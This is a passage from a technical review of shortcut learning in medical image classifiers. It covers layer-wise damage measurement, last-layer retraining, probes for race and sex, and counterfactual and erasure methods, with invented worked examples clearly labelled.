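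To separate the two explanations in MedCLIP, a researcher could compare scores between scanners using only healthy patients, matched for age, sex and X-ray position. If images from one scanner still received higher pneumothorax scores, the probe would be responding to the machine or to something else that differs between the two sites. It would be even better to compare images of the same patients, taken on both scanners while they were healthy.

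### Noise or a letter

Even a proven scanner effect would not show that the cue is noise. Pedersen and colleagues found that images from one scanner carry an "R" marking the patient's right side. A probe could identify the scanner from this letter. Because the letter is a localised cue, the early jump would then contradict the idea that localised cues appear late. The probe could also use brightness, contrast or the texture left by the machine's software.

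Sourget and colleagues interviewed a radiology resident, who named the scanner as the main source of variety in chest X-rays because manufacturers process images differently, which changes their texture. PadChest records only the manufacturer, but machines from one manufacturer can use different software. The label "Philips" may therefore cover several textures, making a single scanner signature harder to isolate.

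An easy test would be to cover the "R" and run the probes again. If healthy patients' scores stayed the same, the letter would not be affecting the probe. The test would also need to cover the same area in images from the other scanner, because a blank patch in only one group would be a new cue. Pasting the letter into images that lack it would test whether adding it changes the scores.

The subgroup scores are little help in choosing between these cues, because one of the two scanner groups in Pedersen and colleagues' test had only four pneumothorax cases. One more patient could substantially change that group's AUROC and calibration curve. The healthy images are much more useful because there are thousands from each scanner, and a false rise in their scores would be visible without more pneumothorax cases.

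## Retraining blocks of layers to see where the damage arises

With MedCLIP, a newly fitted probe could have learned the cue from its own training data. Retraining part of a network without the shortcut and measuring how much accuracy comes back avoids this problem. *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) proposed such a method and tested it with small patches added to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. A longer study by the same researchers extended it to other cues and architectures.

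### Hybrid networks

The method starts by training two networks of the same design, a clean one on images in which the cue does not correlate with the label and a skewed one on images in which it does. Both then classify clean test images. With one kind of watermark in CIFAR-10, a clean ResNet-18 misclassified 4.3% of the test images and a skewed one misclassified 25.3%. The difference, 21 percentage points, is the damage from the shortcut.

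To attribute the damage to particular layers, Tsoy and Konstantinov train hybrid networks. They choose a set of blocks, A, and train a third network alongside the clean one. This hybrid uses the clean network's weights in A, and its other blocks are trained on skewed images. The opposite hybrid uses the skewed network's weights in A, and its other blocks are trained on clean images. Because the networks train simultaneously, the hybrid's other blocks can adapt to the copied ones throughout training.

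Let E_clean and E_skew be the error rates of the clean and skewed networks on clean test images. Let E_c(A) be the error rate when the blocks in A come from the clean network, and E_s(A) the error rate when they come from the skewed one. Adding and subtracting a hybrid's error rate splits the damage in two ways:

E_skew − E_clean = [E_skew − E_c(A)] + [E_c(A) − E_clean]

E_skew − E_clean = [E_s(A) − E_clean] + [E_skew − E_s(A)]

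In the first equation, the first bracket is the error that disappears if the blocks in A never see the shortcut. The remaining blocks saw it, but without the help of A they could not turn it into as many mistakes. As a share of the damage, this is the spurious feature encoding of A:

encoding(A) = [E_skew − E_c(A)] / [E_skew − E_clean]

The first bracket of the second equation is the error that remains when A comes from the skewed network and everything else learns from clean images. The other blocks have every reason to use the core feature, so if they still fail, A has probably lost some of it. The share is the core feature forgetting of A:

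forgetting(A) = [E_s(A) − E_clean] / [E_skew − E_clean]

"Encoding" here means a share of the extra error. A probe may read a cue perfectly from a layer whose encoding is zero, because the same layer in the clean network may also pass the cue on.

Suppose a network has three blocks, and its error rate is 5% in the clean version and 25% in the skewed version. The invented figures below are for a network with no borrowed blocks, then with one more block borrowed at a time, starting from the input.

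| Borrowed blocks (A) | Error, A clean | Encoding | Error, A skewed | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| First | 19% | 30% | 5.4% | 2% |
| First and second | 7% | 90% | 8% | 15% |
| All three | 5% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

A block's contribution is the increase from one row to the next. For encoding, the contributions are 30%, 60% and 10%, so the second block matters most. For forgetting, they are 2%, 13% and 85%, so most of the forgetting happens in the third block. Retraining the third block is therefore almost enough to fix a network that already has the shortcut, although a clean second block would have prevented much of the shortcut in the first place.

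### Datasets and networks

The longer study used three image datasets. The researchers added either weak or strong watermarks to CIFAR-10. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, so that the background usually matches the type of bird. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the cue comes from which portraits the training set includes. The usual task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the cue. Each skew also had a rare and a common form.

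VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are older convolutional networks, and ConvNeXt-T is a more recent one. DeiT-Ti is a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and passes information between them at every layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six parts: the first layer, four blocks and the last layer, which turns the features into class scores. For most of the results below, they fine-tuned pretrained networks with the AdamW optimiser.

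The damage varied widely. With the strong watermark in its common form, error rose from 7.2% to 52.4% in VGG-11 but only from 1.9% to 11.6% in ConvNeXt-T. On CelebA, error rose from about 6% to about 20% in all four networks. Pretraining helped. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the strong watermark reached 48.4% error, nearly twice that of the fine-tuned one.

### Why one block at a time gives odd totals

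No single block accounted for all the damage. In the fine-tuned networks with common skews, block 3 of ConvNeXt-T on Waterbirds accounted for the largest share of encoding, about 78%. Individual blocks accounted for much less of the forgetting, and none exceeded 10% on the strong watermark.

The individual shares also don't add up to 100%. For DeiT-Ti on the strong watermark, the six encoding shares add up to about 151% and the six forgetting shares to about 3%. If a cue has to pass through several blocks before it can affect the answer, a clean version of any of them will interrupt it, so the same reduction in error is counted once for each block. The forgetting shares are low because when only one block comes from the skewed network, the other five learn from clean images and can compensate for it.

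On CelebA, even DeiT-Ti's encoding shares add up to only 15%. A single clean block did little to stop the shortcut there, presumably because the other blocks used it in another way. Replacing activations one path at a time has the same problem when the cue travels along several paths.

On CelebA, VGG-11's error rate rose from 21.3% after ordinary skewed training to 32.5% when block 4 came from the clean network, which gives that block an encoding of −73%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the clean block was badly suited to carrying the cue, so the blocks around it mixed the cue with core features and corrupted those features. This explanation is plausible but untested. The result does show that a block's encoding reflects how the block works with the others, so a negative encoding is not evidence that the block resists shortcuts.

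### Early encoding and late forgetting

Adding blocks cumulatively from the input avoids these odd totals because the contributions must add up to 100%. The table gives the contributions in ResNet-18 for the common skews, with the strong watermark for CIFAR-10. A few are slightly negative because the error rates vary between runs.

| Measure and dataset | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Last layer |
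|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 6.7% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Encoding, CelebA | 0.7% | −3.2% | 9.2% | 23.0% | 64.5% | 6.2% |
| Forgetting, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 76.1% |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 28.6% | 67.0% |
| Forgetting, CelebA | −0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 80.2% |

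The networks encoded watermarks earlier than the CelebA cue. In ResNet-18, the largest contribution for watermarks still came as late as block 3, and the largest for CelebA came from block 4. In DeiT-Ti, blocks 1 and 2 together contributed 80% of the watermark encoding, and the largest contribution for CelebA also came from block 4.

The last layer contributed almost nothing to encoding the watermark. A ResNet-18 with only its last layer trained on skewed images, and the rest taken from the clean network, had an error of 4.2% on images that all followed the skew, the same as the clean network. The fully skewed network had an error of 0.3% on those images because it used the watermark. The clean network's features evidently contained little information about the watermark for the last layer to use. On CelebA, however, the last layer of ConvNeXt-T contributed 17.5%, so the clean network's features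 already carried some of the cue.

Forgetting was concentrated in the last layer of every network. Across the four architectures and three datasets, training a new last layer on clean images while keeping the skewed network's other layers unchanged could undo 67% to 88% of the forgetting. In ResNet-18 with the strong watermark, this would reduce the error from 25.3% to about 9%, compared with 4.3% for the clean network.

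A new last layer trained on frozen features is a task probe at the deepest point of the network. Its success means that the core features were still present and linearly decodable, although the network's original last layer made little use of them. Most forgetting, by this measure, therefore happens without any loss of information.

Making the skew more common mainly increased the forgetting that a new last layer could repair. In DeiT-Ti, the damage from the strong watermark was 5.2 points when the skew was rare and 14.1 when it was common. Multiplying these figures by the published shares shows that the repairable part grew from about 3 points to 11, while the rest grew from about 2 points to 3. This suggests that the core features deteriorated only slightly and that most of the added damage came from the last layer using them less.

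Tsoy and Konstantinov interpret the results to mean that a network's earlier layers encode the cue and its later layers progressively lose the core feature because the cue is already predictive. Their experiment does not show which process comes first during training.

### A repair in the last layer does not locate the cause

In the earlier invented example with a lung feature and a drain feature, network B differs from the sound network A only in the weight its classifier gives the drain feature. Replacing the classifier repairs B completely because the fault was there.

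The faulty second block of network C adds four times the drain feature to the lung feature. For an untreated patient with a collapsed lung, the final features are −2 for the lung and −1 for the drain. A new classifier with weights of 1 and −4 gives a score of −2 + 4 = 2, the same as in network A. These weights also give the right score for the other three patients. A new last layer would therefore repair C as completely as it repairs B, even though C mixed the cue into the lung feature one block earlier. A high share of forgetting in the last layer shows that the shortcut can be repaired there, but it may have arisen earlier in the network.

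### Retraining only the last layer

The practical version of this repair predates the measurement. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks normally, then replaced the last layer with a new one fitted on a small set of images in which every combination of label and cue was equally common. They called the method deep feature reweighting. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights on irrelevant features towards zero. To use more of the available data, they fitted it ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

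They scored each network by its accuracy on the group where it did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

The averages weight each group by its size in the training data, where the cue usually works, so they should drop somewhat when a network stops following the cue. The worst-group figures are close to those of Group DRO (91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA), which retrains the whole network and gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss. Group DRO also needs the cue labelled in the training images, while Kirichenko and colleagues needed those labels only in a small validation set. The new layer should be trained on images the network has not trained on, since reusing training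 images gave significantly worse results.

A direct test on Waterbirds supports the idea that the bird features remain intact. When background and bird always matched in training, the network classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly. On the same birds against a plain grey background, it reached 94%, nearly as good as a network trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's class scores for an image were roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Real networks can therefore resemble network B, where a strong cue outweighs an intact core feature.

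These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may already have had good bird features before training on waterbirds. The researchers therefore also trained ResNet-20 networks without pretraining, on stacked pictures similar to those of Murali and colleagues. The upper half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 as the cue, and the lower half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the cue always matched the label in training, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group. A logistic regression on the last features could still separate 7s from 9s and coats from dresses with high accuracy, but it failed for cars and trucks, where the core feature was much harder than the cue. When the cue matched the label in only 99% of training images, the regression came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three pairs.

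Murali and colleagues' networks may likewise have learned the lower picture, even where blacking out the upper one reduced their accuracy to chance. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a black upper half is still an input to the network, and that it looks more like a 1 than a 0 because a 1 has fewer white pixels. The network may then classify nearly every image the same way, whatever information its features contain.

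Last-layer retraining has limits on larger problems. ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture. When texture and shape conflicted, the network in this study followed shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.3%, compared with 65.1% for last-layer retraining.

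### When the core feature fades from the layers

Some networks lose the core feature before the last layer. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made pictures of objects with ten possible shapes, textures and colours, so they could control which properties predicted the label. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on the pictures and fitted linear probes to the upper layers before and after training.

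When shape and colour predicted the label equally well, colour was almost perfectly readable after training and shape much less so. In two AlexNet layers, shape was even harder to read than in the untrained network. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to read. The untrained networks showed the same ranking (colour, then shape, then texture), so probing a network before training may help predict which cue it will rely on more.

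A second experiment used strings of 32 binary digits. One half of each string held an easy feature that a weighted sum could read, and the other half held a difficult feature that required a nonlinear rule like the one for the two switches. The difficult feature's match with the label was fixed at 90%. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied more on the easy one. Probes at the last hidden layer could read the difficult feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. When the network relied on the easy feature instead, a new last layer would have had almost no information about the difficult one.

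The NeurIPS meta-review of *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) questioned whether the results transfer to realistic data and noted that the study did not control how difficult the visual features were. Kirichenko and colleagues partly answer the question about realistic data. They found that core features could be read in many practical cases, though they accept that one can construct cases in which a network suppresses a predictive feature. Their results with stacked pictures suggest that the danger arises when a cue never fails in training and the core feature is far harder to learn. Some medical collections fit this description. If every patient with a small pneumothorax has a drain, for example, we can't assume that the lung feature can be read from the last layer.

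The results of the block experiments thus differ in degree from Hermann and Lampinen's. In the block experiments, between 12% and 33% of the damage remained after retraining the last layer, mostly because of block 4, so some core information had become unusable in those networks too.

### Does a shortcut have a depth?

Boland and colleagues found that confidence rose in early layers for noise and in late layers for squares, which suggests that each kind of cue has a characteristic depth. The block experiments also indicated that the kind of cue matters. Dataset and architecture explained most of the variation in where fine-tuned networks encoded the cue, while the optimiser and the frequency of the skew mattered more for where they forgot the core feature.

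The depth at which a network encodes a cue can depend on whether the network was fine-tuned or trained from scratch. The first layer contributed 1.1% of the encoding of the strong watermark in a fine-tuned DeiT-Ti and 23.7% in one trained from scratch. Training from scratch also changed the order of the cues, so that networks encoded the backgrounds in Waterbirds earlier than the watermarks.

The two methods also measure different things. A confidence curve shows how confident a probe's predictions are at a given depth, and it can rise at a layer that contributes nothing to the damage. For example, if a bright square is visible in the pixels, the first layer of a clean network probably passes it on just as well as the first layer of a skewed one. Replacing the skewed layer with the clean one would then change little, so the layer's encoding would be near zero, even though a suitable probe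 could read the square there. The last layer can also cause much of the damage by failing to use the core feature, even if probes at every earlier layer read that feature well. An early rise in confidence and late forgetting can therefore occur in the same network.

Where the damage arises matters for choosing a repair. In Boland and colleagues' experiments, training a student to match its teacher only at the final output left much larger gaps than matching intermediate layers as well, which seems to contradict the success of last-layer retraining. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Their student kept learning from images in which the cue predicted the disease perfectly, so training continued to reinforce the cue in its earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on balanced images.

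Tsoy and Konstantinov tested whether their measurements could guide repairs during training. They retrained three of the architectures on skewed data, either changing the learning rate or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) in one or two blocks, or training one block and freezing the rest. A regression based mainly on the encoding and forgetting scores explained 54% of the variation in success when they lowered the learning rate, 36% when they raised it, and 32% when they froze all but one block. For weight decay, it explained 7% or less. They conclude that such repairs should be specific to the dataset and architecture, so a rule such as "freeze the early layers" is unlikely to work everywhere.

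Block retraining takes a lot of computation to provide this guidance. The fine-tuning experiments alone involved 3,840 hybrid networks, and each one needed a clean version of the training data. A developer who had that data could simply train on it. Fitting a new last layer takes minutes once the features are saved and directly tests whether the core feature is still readable, but it requires some images in which the cue and the label vary independently.

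## Hospital, sex and race: when a cue is present but not used

Researchers can also test for a cue by training a new last layer on frozen features to predict the patient's hospital, sex or race instead of the disease. These cue probes often succeed on networks that were not trained to recognise such attributes. Some researchers have concluded from this that the networks use the attributes to make their diagnoses.

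### From readable to used

Spelled out for race, the argument has four steps:

1. A probe on one layer of a disease network predicts patients' race from new images better than chance.
2. The layer therefore contains information about race.
3. The network learned to extract this information when it learned to detect the disease.
4. The network uses the information in its diagnoses.

Step 2 follows from step 1 if the researchers test the probe on enough new patients, because probes can fit noise in small samples. But step 3 does not follow, because a probe can succeed even on a network with random weights, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits.

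Step 4 can fail even when step 3 holds. To detect an enlarged heart, a network has to compare the size of the heart with the width of the chest, and both differ on average between men and women. A probe could recover the patient's sex from these measurements, although the network needs them for the diagnosis and never computes sex. A cue may also reach the last layer through skip connections and receive no weight there, like the drain in network A.

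Published studies rely on this argument. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect findings on chest X-rays, then replaced its last layer with one that predicted race, age or sex. They took the new layer's performance as a sign of whether the network had incorporated these attributes as shortcuts.

### The prediction layer test

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined the use of a cue probe on the penultimate layer, the last one before the classifier, and named it the supervised prediction layer information test (SPLIT). Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, had used the same procedure to show that race could be read from the features of a disease network, and warned that such networks might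 use race in their decisions.

Glocker and colleagues explain the test's weakness with coloured shapes that have two features. If colour depends only on one feature and shape only on the other, a network trained on colour can discard the shape feature, and a probe for shape will fail. But both properties may depend on both features. For example, colour may be given by their sum and shape by their difference. A probe for shape will then succeed perfectly, although shape is irrelevant to colour. It will also succeed if colour and shape are so strongly correlated that solving one task solves the other. This last case is the only one in which the network might be using shape, and SPLIT cannot distinguish it from the previous one, where shape is irrelevant.

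Glocker and colleagues therefore call a positive result necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network uses an attribute. They compare SPLIT to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. The claim about sensitivity is most plausible at the penultimate layer, because the classifier there is linear. If it gives one group systematically higher scores, its weights work as a crude probe for that group. A negative result in an earlier layer is less reassuring, because information can affect the output before a linear probe can easily read it, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) points out.

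To test SPLIT itself, they applied it to four versions of DenseNet-121. Two were trained to detect disease on CheXpert, one on all patients and the other only on patients who identified as White. The third was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the fourth had random weights. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each group from the other two on CheXpert.

| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
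|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph network was not trained on X-rays, so it cannot have learned to extract race for a diagnosis, yet race was as readable from its features as from those of the disease networks. The test for sex used a network trained on men instead of the one trained on White patients. The AUROC was above 0.90 with the photograph network and with the disease networks trained on all patients and on men. These results refute step 3 as a general rule. They show that SPLIT would have given the same result whether or not the disease networks used race, so those networks may still have used it.

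### Other ways to inspect the features

Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. They reasoned that if race helped with the diagnosis, teaching it explicitly might improve the detection of disease. But on CheXpert, the joint network detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary network. The average AUROC for predicting race from the network's features was about 0.17 higher for the joint network, so the ordinary network had encoded race much less strongly than it could have.

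They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the features vary most. In the joint network, sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. The method always produces perpendicular directions, so the right angles between them are weak evidence that disease and race are unrelated. The racial groups also had similar distributions along the disease direction, with no statistically significant differences, which is more informative.

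Both networks' scores for pleural effusion differed significantly between Black and White patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but cautioned that their plots could miss weak links. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports that the same kind of inspection showed larger differences between the sexes and between racial groups in a chest X-ray foundation model (a large pretrained network that developers adapt to many tasks).

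Unequal error rates do not prove that a network uses a cue either. On CheXpert, the disease network wrongly cleared 23% of ill Black patients and 20% of ill White patients. Glocker and colleagues then resampled the test set to give the groups equal sizes and similar ages and rates of disease. The rate was then 20% for both groups, so the original gap probably came from the mix of test patients. Resampling did not remove the gap for pleural effusion, where the network detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

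### Encoding across medical specialties

These attributes are readable in many other networks. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, using different training methods and settings, and further networks on photographs of skin lesions and images of the eye. They then froze the networks and fitted new classifiers to the penultimate layer. These classifiers could predict demographic attributes from the features for all three types of image.

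They also measured a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the rate at which a network misses disease. This gap reached 30 percentage points between age groups. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps:

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
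| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

These are strong correlations, but the networks differed in their training settings, and a setting such as the learning rate could affect both encoding and fairness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not use an attribute it encodes, but they conclude that disease networks do use demographic shortcuts. Their training experiments are better evidence for this than these correlations, because methods designed to correct demographic shortcuts, including one that removes group information from the features, reduced the gaps while keeping a similar AUROC.

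Probes can help developers choose a network even if they do not prove that the network uses an attribute. Yang and colleagues compared ways of selecting a network for hospitals whose data the developer has never seen, across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the network from which the attribute was hardest to predict led to smaller fairness gaps, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data.

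### Comparison with radiologists

Radiologists cannot read some of these attributes from an X-ray. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose 480 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, balanced by sex, age and race. They fitted linear probes to predict these attributes from the frozen features of CheXzero, a model trained to match X-rays to radiology reports, and asked three radiologists to guess the same attributes from the images alone.

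The probes had an AUROC of 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex but much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race. The comparison favours the model because the researchers trained the probes on labelled examples but gave the radiologists no practice. With 480 images, the probes' AUROC for race is also uncertain by about 0.04 or more in either direction, so the published interval of 0.77 to 0.78 is much too narrow.

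CheXzero's rate of missed disease also varied more between groups than the radiologists' did. The researchers suggest that its strong encoding of demographic attributes could explain this. They may be right, but the explanation repeats step 4 of the argument unless someone removes the encoded attributes and checks whether the differences shrink.

### Removing the site from brain scans

Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, carried out such a removal on a network that detects Parkinson's disease. They used brain scans from 426 people with the disease and 409 healthy people at nine sites. A network could use the site as a shortcut if some sites contributed mostly patients and others mostly healthy volunteers. An earlier study, *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database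 for Parkinson's disease classification*, applied the same kind of test as SPLIT to a Parkinson's classifier, for cues such as sex and scanner type.

Vigneshwaran and colleagues instead removed the cue from the activations of the penultimate layer. To do this, they trained a causal generative model, which represents how the attributes of a person and a scan produce the data. In its simplest form, such a model treats the activations h as

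h = g(site) + u,

where g(site) is the contribution of the site and u is everything particular to the person. To produce a counterfactual, one works out u from the person's real activations, then recomputes h with a different site or with none. The classifier can then make a new prediction from the altered activations.

Removing information about the site lowered the AUROC for Parkinson's disease from 0.74 to 0.65, a large loss for a network that began only 0.24 above chance. Removing information about sex changed the AUROC by only 0.004. Vigneshwaran and colleagues conclude that the network used site as a shortcut but not sex.

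### Did the removal also take away the disease?

If Parkinson's disease is more common at some sites than at others, removing everything that varies with the site may also remove information about the disease. This loss can be large enough to produce a result like the published one. Suppose a dataset has two sites of equal size, and 80% of the people at one site and 20% at the other have Parkinson's disease. The network has a single feature, which is higher on average in people with the disease and does not depend on the site. Its AUROC is 0.74.

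A careless researcher might estimate each site's contribution as the feature's average there and subtract it. The average is higher at the first site only because more people there have the disease. If the feature is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, this subtraction lowers the AUROC to about 0.66. The network would then appear to have relied on the site even though it used only the disease.

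A causal model can include the diagnosis as a separate influence on the activations and estimate the effect of the site by comparing people with the same diagnosis. In the invented example, patients have the same average at both sites, and so do healthy people, so the model would correctly remove nothing. But this works only if the model includes every relevant difference. If one hospital treats mostly advanced cases, its patients will have stronger signs of the disease, and a model that accounts only for diagnosis will attribute that difference to the site.

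Researchers who edit images face the same problem. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) acknowledges that changing a shortcut in an image can also change features of the disease. It offers two remedies. The first is to use only images of diseased patients to train the classifier that guides the edits, so that it cannot rely on the presence of disease to recognise the shortcut. The second is to confine the changes to a limited area, which suits a chest drain better than a hospital's traces, since those may cover the whole scan.

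The result for sex is some evidence that the procedure does not damage the activations in general. But it is a weak control for site, because there are nine sites and only two sexes, and sex may be less closely tied to the diagnosis in these data. A better control would shuffle the site labels among people with the same diagnosis. Each false site would then have the same share of patients as the real one, but its members would not have a scanner in common. If removing the false sites also lowered the AUROC, the procedure would be removing information about the disease.

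An even simpler check is to compute the AUROC within each site, like the AUROC within each scanner in PadChest. In the invented example, it would be 0.74 from the start, which would show that the network could do just as well without knowing the site. If the real network's AUROC within sites were about 0.65 before any removal, the shortcut would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Erasing the direction of a probe

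A simpler removal uses the cue probe itself. A linear probe with weights w reads the cue along one direction in the features, and a researcher can erase that direction:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w.

The probe can no longer read the cue from h′. If another linear probe still can, the researcher erases its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. If the predictions then change, the network presumably used the cue. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach for language models in *Amnesic Probing*.

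Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) dispute this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They argue that a probe may rely on features other than the cue, so erasing the probe's direction can damage useful features and leave part of the cue behind. Both errors occur in the earlier example with a lung feature and a drain feature, where network A gives the drain no weight and network B gives it a weight of 4.

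Suppose a researcher trains the drain probe on images in which every collapsed lung has a drain and no healthy lung does. The final features are then always (2, 1) or (−2, −1). Any penalty on large weights makes the probe use both features, in the proportion 2 to 1, because both predict the drain. A probe trained on images where drains and disease are unrelated would use the drain feature alone. The table gives the predicted risk for patients with a collapsed lung after each probe's direction is erased.

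| Images used to train the probe | A, drain | A, no drain | B, drain | B, no drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.12 |
| Drain and disease always together | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| Drain and disease unrelated | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Erasure using the probe trained on the correlated images harms network A, which never used drains. On new correlated images, A's AUROC would drop from 1.0 to 0.5, and the researcher would wrongly infer that A had relied on drains. The same erasure does not repair B, which still predicts very different risks for patients with and without drains. Erasure using the other probe leaves A unchanged and completely removes B's reliance on drains.

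Balanced images solve the problem here because the example has only two features and each represents one thing. In a real network, the same features may represent both the drain and the lung, and nonlinear traces of the cue can remain after all the linear ones are removed. *ShortKit-ML* also notes that directions associated with a bias can persist after such a projection.

### Erasing 24 attributes from chest X-rays

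In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest application of erasure to medical images. They tested 24 attributes, ten findings and six pretrained networks on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each attribute, they fitted a regression to predict the embedding from the attribute, then subtracted its predictions from the embedding. They trained a new linear classifier for each finding on what remained and measured how far its AUROC fell.

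| Attribute | AUROC of the cue probe | Average loss of AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Of the three attributes, sex was the easiest to read and mattered least, while heart failure was the hardest to read and mattered most. The loss depended much less on how easily an attribute could be read than on how closely it was associated with the finding in the patients' records, which explained 51% of the variation in loss.

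Heart failure causes an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, which are among the findings the classifiers are supposed to detect. Removing everything that goes with heart failure therefore removes core features, so the large loss for heart failure does not mean the classifiers took a shortcut. Removing the site from the brain scans may likewise have removed signs of Parkinson's disease.

The small losses are also hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal. If the original classifier relied on sex but other features could replace it, the new classifier would use those features and perform almost as well. The test therefore measures whether a linear classifier needs the attribute, not whether the original one used it. Applying the original classifier's weights to the altered features would more directly test whether it used the attribute.

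The removal also did not erase the attributes completely. A small neural network could still predict sex from the remaining features with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence about linear use only. They repeated the test on five attributes with a nonlinear form of erasure and compared it with erasing random directions. Erasing sex and race again had the smallest effects, about a fifth of the effect of erasing heart failure.

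### When performance differs between groups

Kim and colleagues also questioned whether the use of race explains differences in performance between racial groups. On average, the AUROCs of the best and worst groups differed by 0.069, far more than the 0.0015 lost by removing race. In the six networks they tested, removing race reduced the difference only from 0.071 to 0.070. CheXzero had the same pattern, with a difference of 0.059 and a loss of 0.0013. This seems to contradict the explanation Yang and colleagues suggested for its bias.

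But the AUROC within a group is a poor measure of whether a classifier relies on race. Removing race by regression subtracts the same vector from the embedding of every patient in a group. If the classifier's weights are fixed, this shifts all the group's scores equally, so the AUROC within the group stays the same even if the classifier relied heavily on race. Only retraining the classifier could change it. The share of patients that a network misses at a fixed cut-off would be a better measure, because it changes when a whole group's scores move up or down. Kim and colleagues found larger differences between groups at such cut-offs than in AUROC.

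### Changing how strongly a network encodes the cue

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, instead trained many networks that encoded an attribute to different degrees and checked whether fairness changed with the degree of encoding. They mainly studied age, which affects the risk of many diseases, so a network may have good reason to use it. They therefore count an effect of age as a shortcut only if it makes the network less fair without considerably improving its performance.

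Each network had two outputs, one for the disease and one for age. During training, the age output sent a correction signal back into the shared layers, and Brown and colleagues multiplied this signal by a chosen factor. A positive factor made the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one made them encode it less. With a factor of zero, the shared layers learned only from the disease output. They trained five networks with each of 25 factors, 125 in all.

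They then froze each network and fitted a probe to predict age from its features. They measured unfairness by how much the true and false positive rates varied with age. If the unfairness comes from a shortcut based on age, networks that encode age less should be fairer. A larger error in the predicted age means weaker encoding, so a shortcut should produce a negative correlation between this error and unfairness.

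They tested this on pleural effusion in NIH-CXR14, where patients with the condition were on average three years older than patients without it. They also removed images from the training data to create one version with a larger age difference and another with none.

| Training data | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 3-year difference | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased, 11-year difference | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
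| Balanced | 0.116 | 0.218 |

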